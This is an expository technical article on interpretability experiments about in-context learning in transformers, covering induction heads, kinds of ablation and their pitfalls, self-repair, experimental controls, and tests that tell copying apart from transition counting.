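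Continued improvement doesn't prove that the model is still learning the grid. It could also come from learning which 16 words appear. We can calculate how far that would take it. The corner squares have two neighbours, the other edge squares have three, and the inner squares have four. The walk visits each square in proportion to its number of neighbours, so a model that guessed evenly among the 16 words would put an average probability of

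$$\frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{4\cdot 2^2+8\cdot 3^2+4\cdot 4^2}{4\cdot 2+8\cdot 3+4\cdot 4} = \frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{152}{48}\approx 0.20$$

on valid words. Taking into account that some words are more common would raise this only to about 0.21. Improvement well beyond that level requires some knowledge of which words are neighbours.

The experiment also tested another explanation. Earlier work had found that the model's internal representations of the words come to form a map of the grid, and suggested that the model uses this map to answer. Removing the top 32 induction heads greatly reduced accuracy but left the map visible, so the map alone isn't enough to produce the answers. Previous-token heads may create the map as a side effect, because they mix each word's representation with that of a neighbour.

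### Choosing among several earlier matches

On the grid, any word that has already followed the current one is a valid answer. In language, usually only some of those words fit. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, "San" has two earlier successors, and only the surrounding words indicate which one should come next.

In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied this with random tokens. They arranged the same eight tokens in four orders and repeated each order eight times, with the repetitions shuffled. A token's successor depends on which order the token is currently in, so a head that attended equally to every token that had followed it earlier would often predict the wrong successor.

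Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to predict these sequences. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and severely damaged the largest, while removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little harm. Some induction heads in later layers, but not those in earlier layers, had learned to attend mainly to successors from the correct order.

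To find out what guided the later heads, Saanum and colleagues trained a classifier on each head's output to tell whether the current group of tokens had the same order as the group before it. They used the term "context-matching heads" for those whose output contained this information. Removing the heads for which the classifier was more than 85% accurate sharply reduced the model's accuracy and the induction heads' ability to attend to the right successors. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads that held little of this information did much less harm. The random heads came from the rest of the network rather than from the same layers, so differences between layers could explain part of the gap.

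In a more specific test, removing one context-matching head from layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model impaired an induction head in layer 14. The induction head still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to select those from the correct order.

The result is surprising because the removed head always attended to the previous token, and in the simplest account of induction, losing such a head should prevent the next layer from finding successors at all. Other heads apparently still supplied information about the previous token. Saanum and colleagues suggest that a chain of previous-token heads can pass information from several tokens back, one step per layer, which lets an induction head match a longer stretch of text.

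### Blocking connections instead of removing heads

Removing a head stops everything it does. Attention knockout stops it from reading only certain positions. Before a head turns its attention scores into shares, the experimenter sets the scores for the blocked positions to minus infinity, so their shares become zero. The other shares then have to add up to 1 again. If the blocked positions had a total share $w$, each remaining share becomes

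$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1-w}$$

A head that normally gives 90% of its attention to the blocked positions now gives the remaining positions ten times their usual attention, so its output may be quite different from normal.

Cutting off the examples requires some care in choosing which connections to remove. The table shows which paths from the examples different knockouts would leave open in the foo/bar prompt from the beginning, if an experimenter applied them to every head in every layer.

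| Attention blocked | Route still open |
|---|---|
| From the final arrow to the labels | The words of the query can read the labels, and the arrow can read those words |
| From each label to the sentence before it | The arrow between them can read the sentence, and the label can read the arrow |
| From the whole query to all the examples | None |

The last knockout is a no-context control. An experimenter can apply it only from a certain layer onward to find out where in the network information from the examples reaches the query. If the score stays the same, the earlier layers had already moved all the information the model needed to the query. If the score falls to the no-context level, those layers had not yet moved anything useful.

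Knockouts can also reveal steps that happen before the query retrieves any information. Crosbie and Shutova describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) that blocked attention from the labels to the preceding example text in the first layers. It showed that information from the examples collects at their labels early in the network. This fits Gao and Gao's account, in which the query later retrieves the information stored at the labels, though they place this storage in the middle layers.

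Crosbie and Shutova used a knockout to test whether induction heads matter because of their induction behaviour. In the top heads, they blocked each token from attending to any token that had directly followed one of the same kind. The table compares this with removing the heads completely, again with ten examples and the top 3% of heads.

| Model and task | Intact | Heads removed | Connections blocked |
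|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 |

In Llama, blocking the connections accounted for most of the performance loss on letters and a little over half of the loss on word pairs. Crosbie and Shutova take these results as strong evidence that the heads rely mainly on the induction pattern.

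The test does not isolate induction. In these prompts, a colon comes before every label and the query ends with a colon, so blocking the final colon from attending to whatever followed an earlier colon blocks it from every label. This would disrupt any head that reads labels at the final colon, whether it selects them by induction or in some other way. Matching colons also isn't enough to choose between "Foo" and "Bar", since both follow a colon. The heads must use additional information to choose, and Crosbie and Shutova call this a "fuzzy" version of induction. A more direct test of that choice would block only the labels of examples that match the query and compare the result with blocking the same number of other labels.

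In InternLM2, blocking the connections did more harm than removing the heads. Crosbie and Shutova suggest that the heads depend on this specific pattern to work properly. A simpler explanation is the rescaling of attention. Removing a head replaces its output with an average, while blocking its connections makes it output a concentrated mixture of the tokens it can still attend to, which may disrupt later layers more than the average does.

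## When does an ablation give a misleading answer?

An ablation gives a misleading answer when the score falls for reasons unrelated to the examples, or when it does not fall even though the intact model was using the removed part.

### What to put in place of a missing part

When an experimenter removes a head, later layers still need an input, so something has to replace the head's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe two ways this can do damage. "Deletion" is the loss of the output's information. "Spoofing" is the effect of a misleading replacement, which either resembles the head's output for a different input or is inconsistent with the network's other activations in a way that never occurred in training.

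Suppose two heads each add a number to a total, and the model answers "foo" if the total is positive and "bar" if it is negative. Head 1 outputs 6 when the examples favour "foo" and 4 when they favour "bar". The next layer subtracts the average, 5, so head 1 contributes +1 or −1. Head 2 always contributes +2 or −2, with the correct sign. If the experimenter replaces head 1's output with its average, head 1 contributes 0 and every answer stays right. If the experimenter replaces it with zero, head 1 contributes −5, which outweighs head 2, and the model always answers "bar". Accuracy falls to 50%, although both replacements removed the same information.

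In the table, $A(x)$ is a component's output on input $x$, and $X'$ is another input drawn at random. $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, and $M(X,a)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$.

| Ablation | Replacement for $A(x)$ | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Zero may be far from any usual output |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | The average may be a value that never occurs |
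| Resampled | $A(X')$ | Later layers receive information about the wrong input |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$ | The fitted constant may supply part of the answer |

Li and Janson compared zero, mean and resample ablation with replacing a component's output by an optimal constant, the one that minimizes the loss. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the optimal constant raised the loss by only 11.1% as much as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. Like the other replacements, the constant carries no information about the individual sentence, so they attribute the extra loss from the other methods to spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later parts of the model. By that reckoning, spoofing accounts for almost nine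 tenths of the typical effect of zero ablation.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced the values of a randomly chosen half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with each neuron's most common value, 49.7% with its mean and 48.0% with zero. With values from random inputs, it fell to between 17.9% and 27.0%. The ranking of the first three methods didn't carry over to an image model, where they did about equally well.

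Mean ablation usually disrupts a model less than zero ablation does. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model had to keep more components under zero ablation to perform well. But if a neuron's activation is usually near −3 or +3, its mean of 0 may be a value that later layers have never received.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal states outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not. One way to detect this is the Mahalanobis distance, which *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, calculates as

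$$D=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

Here $a$ is the replacement, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the component's normal outputs. The library flags distances above 2 by default. If that threshold applies to the raw distance, it is too strict for long vectors, because a normal output of 64 numbers typically has a distance of about 8. The mean has a distance of zero, so this check never flags mean ablation.

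Mean ablation can also miss a head's contribution. A function-vector head may produce nearly the same "give the opposite" signal on every prompt of a task. Replacing its output with the mean over those prompts leaves the signal almost unchanged, so the head looks useless. An optimal constant fitted to the same task has the same flaw. Crosbie and Shutova avoided this problem by averaging over ordinary text.

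### Keeping the other heads' attention fixed

In their main head removals, Olsson and colleagues made the other heads reuse their attention patterns from an intact run, which is called pattern-preserving ablation. Each remaining head then computes

$$r_i=\sum_j A^{\text{saved}}_{ij}\,W_V\,\tilde{x}_j$$

where $\tilde{x}_j$ is the altered residual stream. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used the same method.

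Freezing the attention patterns removes one cause of false alarms but can hide the importance of previous-token heads, so it helps to run the removal both with and without freezing. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.02 nats with frozen patterns and by 0.30 nats without them, most of its effect comes from changing where later heads attend. Some of the 0.30 nats may still be disruption, so the choice of replacement value matters here too.

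### Averaging over the right contexts

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, needed a gentler replacement to find out when language models combine the numbers in a sum such as 42 + 20 − 15. Their context-aware mean ablation removes what a token has gathered from the other numbers, but keeps what it has gathered from the general form of the prompt. If $h_t^{(L)}(X)$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after $L$ layers, the replacement is

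$$\tilde{h}_t=\mathbb{E}\big[h_t^{(L)}(X')\;\big|\;X'_t=X_t\big]$$

The average covers prompts of the same form that have the same token at position $t$. At "20", for example, it covers many prompts that begin with different numbers but have 20 as the second number. The average still represents 20 as the second number in a calculation, but contains no information about the 42.

On sums of three numbers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy barely fell when the ablation covered the first 15 of its 32 layers, but collapsed when it covered 16. In a further test, only the last token could read the others, and only in the next two layers. The model still solved 99.5% of the problems that it solved when intact.

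They also tried four cruder ways to keep the numbers apart in the early layers:

- copying each token's original embedding past those layers
- averaging over contexts of random tokens
- letting each token attend only to itself and the start-of-text marker
- running each token separately, with only that marker before it

Each of these scored zero, so an experimenter who had tried only these would have concluded that the numbers must interact in the first 15 layers.

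Mamidanna and colleagues think the first two ablations fail because they push the model outside its normal range, while the last two fail because they remove information about the form of the problem. The model may need that information early on. If so, the cruder tests correctly show that the tokens need some context, and only the conclusion about the numbers is wrong.

Blocking attention to the start-of-text marker alone severely damaged performance. Many heads give this marker a large share of their attention, so an attention knockout that blocks the examples in a few-shot prompt should leave the marker visible.

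Nobody has shown that context-aware averaging works equally well for few-shot prompts. In the foo/bar task, the average would have to include prompts with both pairings. If "foo" meant good news in every averaged prompt, the averaged vector at "foo" could still contain the pairing that the ablation was meant to remove.

### When later layers make up the loss

Removing a useful head may do little harm because another head already provides the same information. Later layers may also compensate for the removal, which researchers call self-repair.

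In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the direct and total effects of layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured effects on the logit of the model's preferred answer (its raw score before conversion to a probability). A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to this logit. Its total effect is the change in the logit when an experimenter replaces that output and lets the later layers respond.

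For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal can also disrupt the layers after it. In the middle layers, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that contributed 2 would appear to contribute only 0.6. The later response tracked the direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the two shared 92% of their variance.

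After the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late feedforward layers that normally lower the preferred answer's logit lowered it less. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn such backups from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it.

Only a backup, which takes over when a component is removed, makes an ablation understate what the intact model used. Suppose instead that attention adds 3 to a logit and a feedforward layer always subtracts 70% of whatever attention adds. Attention's net contribution is 0.9, and removing attention lowers the logit by 0.9. The ablation is correct here, and the direct effect of 3 overstates attention's importance.

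Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

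Some of this repair needs no backup at all. Before a model produces its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that grows with the size of the stream. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

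Zero ablation can understate a head's importance by shrinking LayerNorm's divisor, which scales up the remaining output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank every time with zero ablation, compared with 98.75% of the time with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampling. Zero ablation can also exaggerate a head's importance by disrupting later layers. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or freezing the divisor.

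According to one anecdotal observation, induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be self-repaired, which would make results from removing them easier to trust. However, the self-repair measure behind this observation covers direct effects, and previous-token heads work largely through later heads.

Researchers can look for backups by removing suspected substitutes together. If removing either of two heads alone lowers the score by 1 point but removing both lowers it by 25, neither single-head result shows how much the pair contributes.

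### How test-time and retrained results can disagree

Removing a part at test time tests whether the trained model relies on it, while retraining without that part tests whether another model could learn to do without it. The two ablations can therefore give opposite results that are both correct.

In Chaudhry and Gadkari's Task A, the model has to decide which of two clouds a point belongs to. A trained model could split this computation between its two attention blocks. Block 1 would bring the average of the class 1 examples to the query, block 2 would bring the average of the class 0 examples, and the last feedforward layer would pick the class whose average is closer to the query.

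If we remove the attention in block 2 at test time, zero and mean ablation give the same result. The clouds are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the head's average output over many episodes is zero. After either ablation, the feedforward layer compares the query's distance from the class 1 average with its distance from zero. The squared distance from the class 1 average is about 17 or 21, depending on the query's class, while the squared distance from zero is typically about 160. The model therefore answers 1 practically every time and scores 50%.

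A new model trained without attention in block 2 can learn to collect both averages with two heads in block 1 and score about 79%. The task therefore doesn't require attention in block 2, even though the original model relies on it completely.

Aoyama and Wilcox found a disagreement in the other direction. They studied how well language models' word probabilities predict human reading times. The fit peaks early in training and then often gets worse, and they suspected that specialised heads forming around the peak cause the decline. They removed heads one at a time from trained models and computed 200 correlations between a head's specialisation and the effect of removing it. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

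They then trained small models with a penalty on the attention patterns of these heads. For induction, the training loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in P(i)}A_{ij}$$

where $P(i)$ contains the positions to which an induction head would attend from position $i$. The penalty cut induction scores almost to zero and lowered in-context learning scores. Its effect on the fit to reading times was mixed, but a similar penalty on heads that follow grammatical structure tended to improve the fit. Their explanation is that these heads change what the model learns afterwards, which removing them at the end cannot undo. The models kept all their heads, so this was a milder intervention than retraining without a component.

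### When retraining simply fails

A retrained model may fail to learn a task that it could perform with the right weights. This probably happened to Chaudhry and Gadkari's models when the labels were in separate positions or when a fifth of the labels were flipped.

An ablation can also mislead if training stops too soon. In-context learning often appears abruptly after a long period with little progress, and until then, a model that learns slowly has the same score as one that can never learn. In the Pythia models, a comparison that ended at step 10,000 would have detected the induction heads but missed the function-vector heads, which formed later.

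A few failed runs are weak evidence that a task is impossible. If each run has a 30% chance of success, three runs will all fail about 34% of the time, and ten will all fail about 3% of the time. Even if all three runs fail, a success rate as high as 63% is compatible with the result at the 95% level. Researchers should also publish every run's score, because an average of 60% could come from two runs at 50% and one at 80%.

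The next check is to train the altered model for longer and try other learning rates, since the best settings for the full model may not suit the altered one. If the loss is still falling when training stops, or one run suddenly improves late in training, the original training was too short.

A stronger check uses a variant researchers know is solvable. For Task A with one attention block, they could set the weights by hand to compute the two class averages. If that network scores 79% and networks trained from random weights score 50%, training caused the failure. Researchers could also start with an easier version of the task, with fewer dimensions or no shift, and gradually make it harder. One success proves that the altered network can do the task, but proving that it can't requires a mathematical argument, such as the one for networks without attention.

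### Controls that a careful study reports

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed the components that seemed important for a task and, for comparison, a random set with the same number of heads and feedforward layers. They measured the importance of the chosen set as

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random removed}}-\text{acc}_{\text{chosen removed}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

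They applied this to five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For five of the tasks, removing the chosen set did clearly more harm than removing the random one. But removing the components chosen for a different task did nearly as much harm. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing components and 5.4 with another. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were chosen for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feedforward layers. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

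A set of heads can therefore pass the random control because the model needs those heads for almost everything. To find out whether they matter for using examples, an experimenter also needs a task that requires none, such as the same questions without examples. If $G$ is the context gain, the relevant share is

$$\frac{G_{\text{random removed}}-G_{\text{chosen removed}}}{G_{\text{intact}}}$$

Suppose the intact model scores 80% with examples and 50% without. After a random removal, it scores 76% and 48%, and after removing the chosen heads, 60% and 47%. The gain from examples is therefore 30 points in the intact model, 28 after the random removal, and 13 after removing the chosen heads. Removing the chosen heads reduces the gain by 15 points more than the random removal does, which is half the original gain. The report should also include the scores with and without examples, since general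 damage can increase the gain.

| Control | Mistake that it helps to catch |
|---|---|
| Random components, equal in number and type and from the same layers | Mistaking general damage for a specific effect |
| A task that needs no examples | Mistaking heads that every task needs for heads that handle examples |
| At least two replacement values | Mistaking the effect of the replacement for lost information |
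| Joint removal of likely substitutes | Overlooking a head because another one can take over |
| Matched parameters in retrained models | Mistaking a smaller model for one that lacks a mechanism |
| Several random masks, component sets and fillers | Relying on one unusual draw, or on filler that changes answers itself |
| Several training seeds | Mistaking a failed run for an impossible task |

Matching parameters can change a result completely. It nearly erased the lead that standard transformers had over attention-only models of the same depth.

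Confidence intervals have to cover the kind of variation that matters for the claim. With 200 test questions per task, as Li and Subramani used, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±7 points. More questions would narrow the interval but wouldn't measure how much results vary between training runs. For retrained models, the interval should come from the differences between seeds. A 95% interval then extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average with three seeds, and about 0.7 with ten.

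## Can ablations reveal which algorithm the model runs?

An ablation can show that a model needs its examples without showing what it computes from them. Suppose a prompt contains the examples 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6, followed by the query 4. A transformer could plausibly produce its answer in at least four ways.

| Algorithm | How it gets an answer | Answer for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | Copies the output of the most similar input | 6 |
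| Kernel averaging | Averages all the outputs, giving more weight to similar inputs | 5.6 |
| Transition counting | Uses how often each output has followed this exact input | None, because 4 has not appeared before |
| Gradient-like fitting | Adjusts a formula, here $y = wx$, until it fits the examples | 8 |

The kernel average here gives example $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{-(x_q-x_i)^2/2}$, where $x_q$ is the query.

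All four algorithms need both the examples and attention, so removing either one drops the score to the same floor, whichever algorithm the model runs. Randomly dropping part of the context helps only a little in telling the algorithms apart, because very different strategies can produce nearly the same curve.

### Tests that separate the algorithms

The algorithms overlap, which makes them harder to tell apart. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, show that kernel averaging turns into nearest-neighbour lookup as the kernel narrows. If the width in the example above is 0.3 instead of 1, the average differs from 6 by less than a millionth. When the inputs are discrete tokens and only exact matches get weight, the same formula is equivalent to counting transitions.

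Gradient-like fitting is also close to averaging. Gradient descent changes $w$ in steps that reduce the squared error on the examples. Starting from $w = 0$, one step of size $\eta$ gives the answer

$$\hat y = \eta\sum_i (x_i x_q)\,y_i$$

This is a sum of the outputs, each weighted in proportion to the product of its input and the query. With $\eta = 1/14$, it gives 8. The weights add up to about 1.7, so the answer can exceed every output in the prompt. The weights in a kernel average add up to 1, so its answer can never exceed 6, the largest output.

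An experimenter can tell two algorithms apart only by finding an input on which their outputs differ. The predictions below follow from the algorithms' definitions.

| Algorithms to separate | Change to the prompt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup and averaging | Change the output of the second-nearest example | Lookup gives the same answer, and averaging gives a new one |
| Lookup and counting | Show one input ten times, followed by B seven times and C three times | Lookup copies one output, and counting gives B 70% and C 30% |
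| Lookup and fitting | Ask about an input outside the range of the examples | Lookup repeats an output from the prompt, and fitting can go beyond them |
| Averaging and counting | Ask about an input that is close to earlier ones but equal to none | Averaging uses the close ones, and counting has no data |
| Averaging and fitting | Change the output of a distant example | Averaging barely changes, and fitting can change a lot |
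| Counting and fitting | Exchange the symbols for the inputs throughout the prompt | Counting gives the same answer, and a fit to the numbers gives a new one |

In the example above, adding 7 to the output for the input 1 raises the kernel average by 0.1 and the fitted answer by 2.

The test for telling lookup from counting works only on individual prompts. A model that always copies what followed the latest match gives nearly all the probability to either B or C on any one prompt. Averaged over many prompts, though, it gives B about 70%, just as a model that counts would.

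### Does a small transformer count transitions?

Bao and colleagues tried to identify the algorithm by comparing a transformer's forecasts with those of a known statistical model. Their transformer had two layers with one attention head each. They trained it on a series of measurements from a single dynamical system (a set of equations that determine how a state changes over time), then had it forecast a different system. They repeated this for 100 pairs of systems. They converted each measurement into one of 100 possible tokens, and the context held 512 tokens.

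The comparison was with Markov chains fitted directly to the new system. A chain of order $k$ predicts the next token from the last $k$ tokens. One token is rarely enough, because the series records only one of the system's variables. For instance, it takes two successive positions of a pendulum to tell which way it is swinging. The set of states that a system settles into is called its attractor. According to Takens' theorem, $2d+1$ successive values are enough to reconstruct the main geometric features of an attractor of dimension $d$.

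To test whether the transformer adapts to the attractor's dimension, Bao and colleagues used Lorenz-96, a system that can have any number of variables. They varied the number from 3 to 25, though the transformers had trained only on systems with three. For each version, they found the Markov chain whose predictions were closest to the transformer's, and the order of that chain grew roughly in proportion to the dimension. The model isn't given the dimension, so it must be picking up something related to it from the context.

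They also estimated how likely the transformer's forecasts were to move from one short string of tokens to another, and put these probabilities in a matrix. Its largest eigenvalues closely matched those of a matrix computed from all the system's variables. These eigenvalues describe how quickly the effect of the system's starting state fades. With two regions and a 10% chance of switching at each step, for example, the second eigenvalue is 0.8, so any initial difference between the two regions' probabilities shrinks by a fifth at every step.

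The error in the forecasts' long-run distribution fell roughly in inverse proportion to the context length, as the formula for errors in counting predicts. Bao and colleagues conclude that the transformer reconstructs the system's state from recent values and then estimates its transition probabilities from the context.

This is much more specific evidence than a drop in accuracy without context, but it does not rule out copying. The matrix pools predictions from many contexts that ended in the same string, so a model that copied what followed a single earlier match would still give the right frequencies after pooling. Copying could also explain the one-over-length result. A model that replays a stretch of its context reproduces a sample from the system, and a longer context allows a longer stretch, so the model's long-run distribution should improve with context length.

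Another of their results suggests that the weights still influence the forecasts. The loss on a new system rose with the difference between its transition probabilities and those of the training system, with a rank correlation of 0.72 over 500 pairs. They expected the loss to be approximately

$$H(p_{\text{new}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_{\text{train}})$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the new system's transitions and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two systems. But this is exactly the loss of a model that ignores the context and applies the training system's transitions to the new one. A model that only counted transitions in the context would have no reason to do worse on unfamiliar systems, unless they also happened to be harder to predict. The transformer probably combines what it counts with what it learned in training.

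When they retrained the model with longer contexts, the loss on the training system kept falling, but the loss on new systems levelled off early. They suggest that the model needs only the statistics of short strings, which a moderate context can supply. The loss could level off even if the error from counting strings were inversely proportional to context length, because the loss also includes the system's own unpredictability. Suppose this unpredictability contributes 1.5 nats and the counting error contributes 0.04 nats with 128 tokens. With 512 tokens, the counting error falls to 0.01 nats, but the total loss only falls from 1.54 to 1.51 nats. The plateau would also appear if the remaining errors came from the model's weights.

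Removing a component from this transformer would not show whether it copies or counts. Both algorithms need two attention layers, as induction does, so removing attention from either layer would break both.

### Or does it copy the closest match?

Zhang and Gilpin argue that large forecasting models often rely on copying. (Gilpin also co-wrote the transition-counting paper.) The algorithm they call context parroting finds the earlier stretch of the context most similar to the last few values and copies what came after it. Their main example is Chronos, a forecasting transformer with 200 million parameters that turns values into tokens much as Bao and colleagues' model does. When Chronos forecast a well-known chaotic system, its prediction closely followed the continuation of a similar earlier stretch.

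They then used the copying algorithm alone to forecast 135 chaotic systems. Its forecasts stayed accurate for an average of 2.15 Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is roughly how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. The average was 1.68 for Chronos and between 0.79 and 1.07 for three other large forecasting models.

These scores show that copying forecasts such systems well, but not that the models copy. A model that ran the same algorithm would have had the same scores. The three weaker models often drifted towards the average of the series instead of repeating earlier oscillations. Chronos did better than copying when the context was short, so it must also use another method. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that it continues the local trend.

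Copying also predicts how errors should depend on the amount of context. On an attractor of dimension $d$, the number of earlier points within a distance $\epsilon$ of the current one is roughly proportional to $L\epsilon^d$, where $L$ is the length of the context. The nearest neighbour is at the distance where this number is about 1, so

$$\epsilon \propto L^{-1/d}$$

Halving the distance requires a context four times as long when $d = 2$ and sixteen times as long when $d = 4$. The error of a one-step forecast should shrink at the same rate. Zhang and Gilpin used the copying algorithm to measure this rate for each system, and the rates had a correlation of about 0.85 with $1/d$.

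An experimenter could use this to test a trained transformer. The counting error falls as one over the context length in any dimension, provided that every relevant state has occurred many times. This error depends on squared differences in probability, so it is on a different scale from the distance to the nearest neighbour. When $d = 2$, the square of that distance also falls as one over the context length, so the test needs attractors of other dimensions.

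In a deterministic system, nearly identical stretches tend to have nearly identical continuations, at least for a while, so copying one continuation gives almost the same short-term forecast as averaging them all. It would be easier to tell which the model does with a random process, in which the same string often has different continuations.

### Is copying needed for in-context learning to develop?

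A trained language model that does well without its induction heads could still have needed their copying earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest, for example, that function-vector heads develop from induction heads. To find out whether copying was a necessary stage, researchers have to change the training.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues did this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025, for EMNLP 2026) with a method they call HAPAX. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model on ordinary text, but left out the loss on any token that completed a pair already present in the context. If "Harry Potter" appears twice, the second "Potter" does not count towards the loss, but the second "Harry" does. The model still receives the whole text as input, but training rewards learning to copy much less. The rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

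On repeated sequences of random tokens, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than that of a model with ordinary training. Training on fewer tokens did not cause this drop. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model scored 93.7%, a model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random scored 93.5%, and the HAPAX model scored 13.3%.

The main test used 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of extracting it from the input. For example, it has to give the capital of Egypt after seeing several countries with their capitals. In some tasks, an earlier example can still happen to have the same answer as the query, so Şahin and colleagues repeated the test without such examples. The table gives the average accuracy with five examples.

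| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Overall, HAPAX almost matched the ordinary model on the standard test and beat it when the answer was excluded. The ability also appeared at about the same time in training in both models.

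HAPAX's 7-point lead when the answer is excluded from the examples probably overstates its advantage. Its training never rewards it for repeating a pair, so it may learn that whatever followed a colon before is unlikely to follow one again. This helps when the examples never contain the right answer, whereas the ordinary model's tendency to repeat what followed earlier colons leads it to wrong answers. The linguistic and translation tasks give a fairer comparison, because excluding the answer hardly changes their scores. HAPAX did better on both, although neither model could translate much.

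On the sentence-level tasks, by contrast, accuracy on the standard test fell from 39.2% to 9.4%. The large effect of excluding the answer suggests that these tasks have few possible labels, so a correct answer often has to repeat one from the examples. The foo/bar prompt has the same property. HAPAX is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to recognise a task from examples without strong copying, but not that it can do without copying when the answer comes from the context.

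The training also changed the attention heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads put more than 80% of their attention on the token that induction would copy, and they developed suddenly. Only one head in the HAPAX model did so, and it developed gradually. Function-vector heads still formed, and the abstractive tasks still depended on them. This makes it less likely that function-vector heads can develop only after many induction heads appear suddenly.

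It also weakens one of the original arguments that the burst matters. Olsson and colleagues' measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, improved abruptly in the ordinary model but got worse during training in the HAPAX model. When Şahin and colleagues applied the measure only to tokens that induction could not predict, the abrupt improvement disappeared from the ordinary model too, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The abrupt change therefore seems to reflect copying rather than in-context learning in general.

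The HAPAX model could still copy, with roughly a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on random sequences, so a weak form of induction may be enough for other abilities to develop. In a stricter version, Şahin and colleagues also excluded tokens that completed pairs similar to earlier ones, such as the same word with and without a space before it. This lowered copying accuracy by 89%. On the standard test, the stricter model did worse than the ordinary one on 17 of the 24 tasks with a significant difference, but with the answer excluded it did better on 16 of 26. The stricter rule excluded more than half of all tokens, which may have prevented the model from learning other things, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from losing copying.

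### One architecture, several solutions

Even if researchers identify the algorithm in one model, another model with the same architecture may run a different one. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed set of $K$ Markov chains. Each chain has 10 states and its own transition probabilities.

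The model can predict the next state by counting the transitions in the sequence, or by identifying which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence and retrieving that chain's transition table from its weights. Coarse ablations can't distinguish these algorithms, because both need the context and attention. Testing the model on a new chain does distinguish them, because only counting works for chains the model has never seen.

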